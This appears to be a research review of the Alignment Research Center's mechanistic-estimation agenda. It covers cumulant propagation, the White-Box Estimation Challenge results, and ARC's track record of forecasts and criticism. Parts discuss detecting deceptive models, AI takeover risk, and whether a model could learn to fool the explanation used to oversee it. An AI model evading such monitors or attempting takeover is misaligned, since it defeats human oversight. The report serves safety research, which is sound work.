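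Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, the method ARC introduced in 2022. The version that tracks means and covariances works like this:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariances.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights. The means and covariances of the resulting sums follow exactly.
3. Treat the sums as jointly normal, and calculate the mean and variance of each one after the activation function. For ReLU, a sum with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has mean 0.4σ and variance 0.34σ² afterwards.
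4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by the average slope of the activation function at each of the two. For ReLU and means of 0, each slope is 1/2, so the covariance falls to a quarter.
5. Repeat for every layer, then read off the means of the outputs.

The assumption in step 3 is nearly true in a wide network because each sum has many terms. Versions that track third and fourth cumulants correct for deviations from this assumption.

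Steps 3 and 4 treat a neuron's own variance differently from its covariance with other neurons. The shortcut in step 4 is safe for two different neurons, because their covariance is typically about 1/√*n* and the terms the shortcut leaves out are smaller still. For a neuron paired with itself, the shortcut would give a variance of 0.25σ² instead of 0.34σ², and this error would not shrink as the network gets wider, because the variance does not. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such terms separately, and in some versions they also track one extra number that summarises the next order of cumulants. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling with width and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

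The Alignment Research Center credits its new benchmark with these discoveries, since it found the details only after reorienting its research around beating sampling. It learned from the comparison with sampling how small the error had to be at each width, then analyzed the error to find which terms were too large.

Tracking cumulants up to order *K* reduces the average squared error to a multiple of 1/*n*ᴷ. At width *n* = 256, ignoring constants, tracking only up to covariances (*K* = 2) would match the accuracy of about 65,000 sample runs with roughly the computation of 256. Wu and colleagues proved that for any fixed depth, the basic algorithm matches sampling up to a constant factor. A version that stores the higher cumulants in compressed form takes time proportional to *n*/ε², which is *n* times faster than sampling, provided ε² is at most about 1/*n*².

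Both theorems concern the average over random weights and assume the activation functions are polynomials. The networks in the paper's main experiments use ReLU, which is not a polynomial, so the theorems do not strictly apply to them, though Wu and colleagues believe the proofs can be extended.

The experiments covered widths from 4 to 256, depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers, and cumulants up to the fourth order. The researchers ran each network on about 17 billion inputs to find the true averages, and measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions or multiplications. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth cumulants did worse than sampling. Spreading the sampled inputs more evenly, a standard improvement on sampling, gained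 a factor of 1 to 10.

ARC's estimates become less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. If so, doubling the depth multiplies the error of the fourth-order version by 16, while sampling's error does not change. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. ARC's programs are also often slower to run than sampling, because nobody has tried hard to optimise them for hardware.

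To test rare outputs, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a check of whether its input exceeds 3, so that the average output is a probability. They gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. With the same computation, sampling does worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. Their method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities around 2 in a million, and it beat every baseline for probabilities down to nearly 2 in 100 million.

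The matching sampling principle does not require accuracy on events this rare, so the result is encouraging for ARC's wider aim. But in a wide random network, rare outputs come mostly from the smooth tail of a nearly normal distribution. A deceptive model's rare behaviour would come from a specific mechanism that training had built, and the experiment contains no such mechanism.

Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can use it in place of a loss measured on samples. Wu and colleagues used this method to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16. It worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimator's guarantees apply only to random networks and the student stops being random once training begins.

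In November 2025 ARC had a demonstration and a proof sketch for an algorithm that was competitive with sampling. The published paper proves that the algorithm can be faster than sampling by a factor of *n*, but for a narrower range of activation functions than the 2025 problem statement, which allowed functions such as ReLU.

### Networks with a trained second layer

ARC's third announcement in 2025 concerned a network with one very wide hidden layer and a single output. The first-layer weights are random and the second-layer weights are trained. ARC wanted an estimator that would work for *any* second-layer weights. The estimator receives advice, and in the "train and explain" version an algorithm has to produce that advice from the record of gradient descent.

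The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the method relies on the low-order cumulants being the largest, and a worst-case second layer can make high-order ones larger. ARC looked instead at the function *f* that maps the input to the value just before the final activation function. The average output can be calculated from the cumulants of *f*.

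A polynomial in the inputs can approximate *f* closely. ARC groups the polynomial's coefficients by degree into arrays, so with *n*₀ inputs the array for degree *d* has *n*₀ᵈ entries. Each cumulant of *f* is then an infinite sum. Each term multiplies copies of these arrays together and adds up the results, a calculation called a tensor network contraction.

The arrays serve as the advice, and ARC found that the advice string has room for all the arrays needed as long as the hidden layer has more than 1/ε² neurons. ARC believed that an algorithm could learn the arrays during training, but it had not finished working out how to add up the infinite sum. Brute force is fast enough when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. When the hidden layer is merely large, the estimator must identify and skip negligible terms, and ARC had only partial results for that case.

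This is the closest ARC has come to a worked example of its plan for trained networks, because the advice comes from watching training and feeds into an estimator. ARC acknowledged that the setting is narrow, since only the second layer is trained, the inputs are normally distributed, and the hidden layer has to be far wider than it would be in practice. ARC was also unsure whether the finished algorithm would be faster than sampling, because it was likely to be complicated. In a discussion of the 2026 paper, one of the researchers wrote that ARC had started to study tensor network contractions in their own right, partly because harder MLPs seemed to need them.

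In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center wrote that designing good white-box estimators for trained networks was challenging "even for tiny models". White-box methods use a network's weights, while black-box methods only run the network and look at its outputs.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC launched the contest with AIcrowd mainly because its methods for random networks become inaccurate with depth and it was very confident that somebody could improve them. It also wanted to find out whether participants using language models could make progress on a well-defined numerical score, and it encouraged entrants to use these models as much as they liked.

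An entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average activation of every neuron. AIcrowd scores only the last layer, and reports the others to show where errors build up. The score for one network is

mean squared error × max(0.5, computation used / budget),

and the lowest average score wins. An entry that uses half its budget therefore halves its score, but using even less brings no further reward. If a program crashes or exceeds the budget, AIcrowd replaces its answer with zeros. Sampling and mixed methods are allowed, although ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. The baselines in the starter kit include mean propagation, and AIcrowd's *Algorithm Ideas* starts its list of strategies with plain sampling.

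| Round | Width × hidden layers | Budget per network (FLOPs) | Prizes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 × 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None | Opened 28 May 2026 |
| Phase 1 | 256 × 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 | Opened 18 June 2026 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 × 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 | Entries due 17 October 2026 |

The computation budget in every round allows about 65,000 runs of the network, if each weight takes one multiplication and one addition. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the reference answers for that phase took about 15,000 times that much computation.

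ARC had hoped other methods would beat sampling, but AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, covers the methods that entrants had published by mid-August. One entrant found that covariance-style propagation had about 40 times the error of plain sampling. Another found that the gain from ARC's own third-order method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order method needed more than 122 GB of memory at 32 layers.

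According to the survey, these networks neither damp nor amplify errors in the estimated means, so the small errors made at each layer accumulate over 32 layers. Many entrants tried to correct the errors as they accumulated, but this often made the estimates worse, because errors from different layers partly cancel and the corrections disturbed the cancellation.

The best-performing published entries improved on sampling by exploiting facts about the network. Doubling the input to a ReLU network of this kind doubles the output, so a method can handle the input's length exactly and only has to average over directions. Two teams independently replaced random directions with the same fixed set of 66,048, chosen to give the exact average for every polynomial up to degree 5. Another team used a quick estimate to sort neurons into those that are always off, always on or switching, and used its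 samples on the switching ones. The fixed directions involve no randomness, but the method still assumes that the network behaves in other directions as it does in these, so it would presumably not be mechanistic by ARC's account.

Mechanistic estimates were still useful for correcting sampling estimates. One entrant calculated the average activations at the sixth layer, compared them with the sampled activations there, and used the difference to correct the final sampling estimate. This reduced the error by a factor of 2.4.

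The survey has large gaps. One entrant counted 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The leading entries had errors of a few billionths, around a hundred times lower than the best published method, and nobody had explained how they achieved this. Some entries may have relied on knowing the public test networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant pointed to a submission that used the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. AIcrowd replied that it ran entries on 50 networks of each kind to compare them. It was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on private networks when Phase 2 opened.

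For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, and said they wanted methods like cumulant propagation to be more competitive. The ratio of depth to width, which Wu and colleagues conjecture determines the error, falls from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which ARC's methods beat sampling by 10 to 100 times. The change is reasonable because ARC's theory was always about wide networks, but a mechanistic winner in Phase 2 would not undo the result of Phase 1. Nobody has yet published a mechanistic algorithm that beats sampling at Phase 1's depth of 32 and width of 256. ARC has claimed that the *best possible* algorithm is mechanistic, and a few weeks of competition cannot prove or disprove that.

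AIcrowd also tightened the rules for Phase 2, disqualifying entries that run code outside its system for counting operations. Phase 1 allowed such code and counted the time it took against the entrant. ARC had warned from the start that entrants could cheat the operation counter.

An early Phase 2 entry suggests that the two kinds of method may work best together. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an estimate that gives 75% of the weight to a form of covariance propagation and 25% to sampling. Its self-reported score on 100 public networks is about 25% better than the baseline, using about 9% of the budget, but this is a single submission. A participant wrote in AIcrowd's forum that the organisers planned to announce the winners on 15 November.

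### Settings without a solution

Michael Winer's June 2026 account is still the newest research post on the Alignment Research Center's blog, and the list of problems ARC cannot yet solve has changed little since then.

| Setting | Why current methods are not enough |
|---|---|
| Deep random MLPs | The error grows with depth, and no known mechanistic method matches sampling when depth increases in proportion to width |
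| Narrow random MLPs | Cumulant propagation relies on width, so it cannot match sampling at ever smaller tolerances if the width stays fixed |
| Random recurrent networks | These apply the same weights again and again and can carry out any computation, so complicated structure is much more likely to arise by chance |
| Random convolutional networks and transformers | ARC has suggested extending its MLP methods to them but has published no result |
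| Trained networks | High-order cumulants can matter, and an estimator probably needs advice from the training process |
| Real-world inputs | Developers have examples of the data but no formula for its distribution |

ARC thinks recurrent networks may be the most informative of the random cases. A mechanistic estimator for them would have to handle something close to arbitrary programs, and ARC thought in 2025 that finding one might be major progress towards the full principle. By June 2026, ARC had spent very little time on concrete problems involving real-world inputs, though Winer thought these problems had become bounded technical questions.

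Trained networks are the main obstacle, and ARC has two related ideas for handling them. The advice could list the high-order cumulants that matter in a given network, with a small update after each step of gradient descent. Or, as Winer suggests, it could compress the weights by describing a special family of networks in which the trained one is typical. ARC knows that the second idea fails as stated. If a network began by scrambling its own weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, the advice might need to describe the scrambled result instead of the weights. Winer complains that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and this applies to both ideas.

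## What ARC said publicly about forecasts, partial results and changes of direction

ARC has changed its main goal several times since 2021. For each change, we can ask whether ARC had stated something beforehand that people could check, whether anyone later reported if it had happened, and how long that took. It also matters who reported it, because an official ARC post, a staff member's personal post and a former researcher's account carry different authority.

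### The forecast for 2022

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress either towards solving ELK or towards understanding clearly why it is hard. They saw many unexplored approaches and little reason yet to think they were stuck.

This forecast has a date but is hard to check, because nobody defined "significant" and the two outcomes cover most ways a year of research could go. Only a year in which ARC learned almost nothing would clearly have refuted it.

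ARC does not appear to have published an assessment of the forecast. At the end of 2022 it published a new plan, which presented mechanistic anomaly detection as a follow-up to the ELK report. ARC called the document an informal description of its current approach and "not a polished product". It explained why the new approach looked promising, but did not compare the year's work with the forecast.

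The forecast could generously be judged to have come true. By the end of 2022, ARC had identified a possible reason why ELK might be impossible, which was that no efficient algorithm might be able to tell real safety from tampering. On a stricter reading, the forecast fell short because ARC had neither a clear example of this nor a solution. ARC could have defended either judgment in a paragraph, which would have shown readers what it meant by "significant".

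ARC was more forthcoming about its contests, whose entrants were waiting for results, than about the forecasts in its research reports. It reported that nobody had won the top ELK prize and that it had made mistakes in judging. It also offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two algorithmic questions from its research. It later closed a contest, apparently the same one, and reported useful submissions but "not any complete solutions".

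### Six months for explanations

Along with the new plan, ARC made a new forecast that it would make significant progress within six months on defining explanations and on checking whether an output occurred because of one. It made no such forecast for finding the explanations, and planned to spend closer to 30% than 70% of its research on that step, partly because a better definition would make the question easier to discuss.

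ARC also said what might make it change course. It was looking for a "decisive" solution, meaning one that has provable properties under robust assumptions about machine learning and comes with a convincing argument that those properties remove the reasons to fear that AI will disempower people. If such a solution were clearly impossible, ARC would feel a strong push towards empirical work. On its website, ARC gives a looser condition. It expects to keep working on similar theoretical problems until it becomes "more pessimistic about tractability" or grows enough to branch out, but it does not say what evidence would make it pessimistic enough.

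ARC again published no verdict when the six months ended in mid-2023. Its 2024 overview still called anomaly detection the most promising way it knew to distinguish one mechanism from another. The closest thing to a verdict came in June 2026, when Michael Winer wrote on ARC's blog that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture. He was speaking for himself and did not mention the forecast. But if nobody could state the problem precisely in 2026, ARC had been too optimistic in 2022 about checking why an output occurred.

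### The missing benchmark

The Alignment Research Center's clearest official admission came in a November 2025 update, in which Eric Neyman wrote that ARC had wanted to produce mechanistic estimates but had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress". He was referring to roughly the three years after ARC's 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, names Neyman as the update's author. He was explaining why he valued the matching sampling principle, and added that ARC's progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen since he first interned there in 2022.

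The admission is slightly too harsh, because Wu and Hilton's 2024 experiment on rare outputs had already tested the methods closest to ARC's theory. Importance sampling did better than those methods. Matolcsi counted this result against ARC, though he also said that these were only first experiments and the evidence was not conclusive.

ARC had a benchmark for one application. The standard it adopted the next year was easier in some ways. Plain random sampling is a much weaker baseline than importance sampling when outputs are rare, and ARC began with average outputs of untrained networks instead of rare outputs of trained ones. The new standard was also stricter, because it required a mechanistic method, a requirement that the best of ARC's own 2024 methods would not have met.

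Neyman distinguished a finished algorithm for random half-spaces from a proof sketch for random MLPs and from partial progress on networks with a trained second layer. He hoped to publish in the coming months. ARC released the first two in 2026 but has not announced a finished algorithm for the third. It also corrected what it had said about the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s, which turned out to be a trivial case. Readers could follow these claims from year to year, unlike the earlier forecasts.

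ARC has not promised legible explanations, and its completed results are mostly averages over random instances. Neyman wrote that an explanation might be as incomprehensible as the network itself. Outsiders can still misread ARC's standard. The Shallow Review calls matching sampling ARC's "current goalpost" and writes that success should allow alignment methods that are both legible to humans and certified in the worst case.

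### Matolcsi's departure and his posts

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is the most detailed public criticism of ARC's plans. David Matolcsi writes in it that he was a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. Soon after joining, he noticed that ARC had not written down many of the main questions it was working on, so even job applicants knew little about them. He volunteered to write them up, and ARC was very supportive.

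He kept postponing the work because he could not describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest picture of them. He apologised for the delay, which he thought was a large part of why ARC had communicated so little. After he resigned, he decided that an imperfect account was better than none. He warned that where he knew of no solution to a problem, somebody at ARC might have one he had failed to understand.

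Matolcsi left ARC because he had become very sceptical that its plans could work. He recalled that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious version a 10–20% chance, whereas he gave it about 0%. He knew this might sound overconfident, but he explained that the stakes were so high that if he had raised the number out of modesty, he would have had to keep working there. He compared ARC to a team building a bridge across the Atlantic, with some researchers laying bricks in Liverpool (studying tiny networks) and others planning the road in New York (discussing how to use explanations that did not exist yet).

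He was less pessimistic about by-products, and thought there was a decent chance that the research would produce some useful empirical technique. If the larger plan failed, he wanted people to judge ARC's results as they would any other work on understanding neural networks, and not to think less of ARC for having had a plan.

ARC supported a former employee in writing three posts about its research agenda, although much of what he wrote was negative, and then advertised them on its blog. ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends all three to readers who want to understand its larger vision and the objections to it, and does not attempt a rebuttal. An ARC researcher commented under the first post that the series described the plan, the usual objections and ARC's usual answers well. This is good evidence of openness, since ARC was directing potential recruits to an argument that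 its main project would fail.

Matolcsi's account of the earlier years is less flattering. If a full-time researcher could not reproduce the plan after more than a year, outsiders had little chance of checking whether it was on track. He also reports that ARC often postponed its hardest questions until it could deal with empirical regularities, the brute facts a model learns from data. He thought ARC was avoiding the problem of empirical regularities because it had made no real progress on it.

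Christiano replied to the post in 2026, after his return. He acknowledged that in 2025 ARC had lacked a clear view of how an explanation should divide its effort. He said that ARC now had "less ambiguous, more falsifiable" answers to most of these questions, and that this would help it succeed or fail faster.

### Christiano's odds in 2026

Before returning to ARC, Christiano was technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When he announced his return in August 2026, he gave numerical estimates of the plan's prospects.

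He described the plan as two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He called this bet much riskier and gave it less than even odds. He argued that mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Since gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour in networks, he thinks it might also find the explanations, if researchers knew how to set up the search.

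Researchers could test this bet by measuring how the computation needed to train a network and the computation needed to explain it grow with the network's size. But ARC would first have to explain some trained networks, and it has not yet done so.

Christiano put the chance of ARC reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. In a footnote, he defined these goals as being able to explain the behaviour of trained models automatically and efficiently, with methods that work for models trained on real-world data and answer questions that sampling cannot. His estimate is at the bottom of the range that Matolcsi attributed to his colleagues, though he and Christiano may not have had exactly the same goals in mind.

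He thought that success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Counting smaller benefits as well, he estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would cut the risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%, which he considered exceptional for a single project.

He added that, because ARC was now pursuing a specific and falsifiable bet, there was a "significant probability" that it would discover a failure within 6–12 months, which is between February and August 2027 if counted from August 2026. He did not say how large the probability was or which result would count as failure. The 2021 forecast was hard to grade because it also used the word "significant". The new forecast is still an improvement, because ARC now has numerical comparisons that it can clearly lose.

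In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Nothing in the announcement suggests he is leaving ARC. He also planned to keep working for the government one day a week. ARC lists him as its executive director and one of its three board members, so he will probably be the one to assess his forecast, unless a current or former colleague does.

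### What readers asked

Some readers questioned Christiano's estimate that existing methods had a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI became broadly superhuman. One found it strange to give those methods a 70–80% chance of lasting when Christiano himself said that current models were already misaligned. He replied that by "break down" he meant that nobody could get competitive work out of an AI system without letting it take over. He added that one of the main arguments against joining ARC was the risk that developers would apply sound methods badly. The reader still thought that most alignment work was adjusting training environments, and saw little reason to expect this to work for superintelligence. Christiano thought it more likely to help than the reader did, but did not pursue the argument.

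Another reader asked what it would mean to explain a chess program if no person could read the explanation. Christiano answered that people would ask how likely the program was to win a particular game, but would never find a statement that it was not trying to win. The estimate would fall in games where it had stopped trying. In the same way, they could ask how likely an incident was to look terrible once somebody investigated it, and the estimate should jump when a model began to attempt a takeover. He conceded that this would miss a takeover that an investigation could not detect. To handle that case, ARC would have to refer to the causes of what people observe as well as the observations.

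A reader trying to interpret NNUE, a type of small neural network that evaluates positions in chess engines, asked whether explaining it would be a meaningful test. Christiano suggested first estimating White's chance of winning from a given position if both sides moved at random, more accurately than by playing out games. Researchers would then use this to estimate how well the network's evaluations predict the result. He guessed that this would be about halfway to explaining a language model. Outsiders could check the first task with only a chess program and a random number generator.

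Asked how detailed the explanations had to be, Christiano said that ARC wanted to explain everything a model had learned, and that it could not yet do so "even for the simplest networks". He said it would be a huge milestone to explain the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of small networks trained on algorithmic tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. He also said that ARC was prepared to give up on a method if it did not scale as well as training does. A reader claimed to have calculated the accuracy of several AlgZoo models exactly from their weights, including one with 432 parameters, but kept the code private and offered to show it to ARC. ARC does not appear to have commented on the claim.

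One reader also raised the worry behind the whole project, asking why a model under pressure to look good would not learn to fool the explanation, just as it might fool a behavioural test. Christiano replied that a loss based on behaviour cannot depend on what a model does outside the training data, while a loss based on a mechanistic estimate can penalise a way of thinking that would lead to bad behaviour on other inputs. This does not settle ARC's older worry that training might exploit the estimator's errors.

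The longest objection was that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, their intentions and the circumstances, so nobody could determine it from the weights alone. Following an instruction literally might be helpful in one case and negligent in another. Christiano's replies to other readers partly address this. ARC is studying computational questions with precise meanings, and plans to move on to events that people can observe. For something like the presence of a diamond, which has no good definition, he has some ideas but "far from a complete story". Writing for ARC, Winer had already called what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda, and did not expect ARC to be able to test techniques for it for years.

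Other readers asked whether the method would work for AI systems that keep learning after release, and whether compact explanations of how models work would also make it cheaper to build capable models. Christiano does not appear to have answered either question.

### Did the goal move because it was hard?

ARC raised a version of this charge against itself in 2022, when it considered whether it was playing a "shell game" that only moved the main difficulty around. Christiano used the same phrase in 2026 to deny it. The record of forecasts and results is mixed:

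| What ARC stated | Could people check it? | Later verdict | Time taken | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021: significant progress on ELK, or a clear sense of why it is hard, by the end of 2022 | It had a date but no measure | None found | – | – |
| Late 2022: significant progress within six months on defining explanations and checking what they account for | It had a date but no measure | Nobody has a well-defined conjecture for anomaly detection | About 3½ years | Winer, speaking for himself |
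| November 2025: three results against sampling, with publication hoped for in the coming months | Yes, by proof or experiment | ARC released two and corrected one claim | Under a year | ARC |
| June 2026: continued failure to find good toy examples of turning structure into advice would be a "huge red flag" | Partly, since it had no date | None yet | – | – |
| August 2026: a significant chance of discovering failure within 6–12 months | It had a date but no stated test | Due by August 2027 | – | – |

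ARC tended to move on when a goal proved hard. It stopped searching for an honest reporter after the breaker had defeated every strategy, and it set anomaly detection aside without defining it. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC also put off creating a general formal language for heuristic arguments. Its newest results concern networks with random weights, which are much further from a deceptive language model than the trained transformers it studied in 2024.

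The belief underlying all these goals has changed less, and it is hard to refute by example, so there would be little warning if it were wrong. Matolcsi mentions the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table of 1s and −1s with that many rows, in which any two rows are perpendicular. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple reason why it would be and could not find one. This more or less committed them to the view that the conjecture is false or that somebody will eventually find a reason.

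Christiano's claim that the current plan is easier to test is nevertheless correct, because anyone can now run an estimator and a sampler with the same amount of computation and compare their errors. ARC has published comparisons in which its methods did worse, including those for networks with eight hidden layers, and the first phase of its public contest favoured variations of sampling. But not every change of direction made the goals easier to test. The ELK game gave a breaker a definite training strategy to attack, and anomaly detection replaced that strategy with an explanation that nobody could define. The charge therefore fits 2022 to 2024 better than the period since.

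ARC could still avoid a clear verdict in 2027. If it fails on deep random networks, it might concentrate on wide ones, as the second phase of its contest already does, and it could describe failure on AlgZoo as a reason to develop better advice. Each response could be sensible research. Christiano has said that failure to explain purely computational systems could no longer be blamed on empirical regularities, but he has not said how long ARC should spend on AlgZoo, or on any other trained network, before concluding that the bet has failed.
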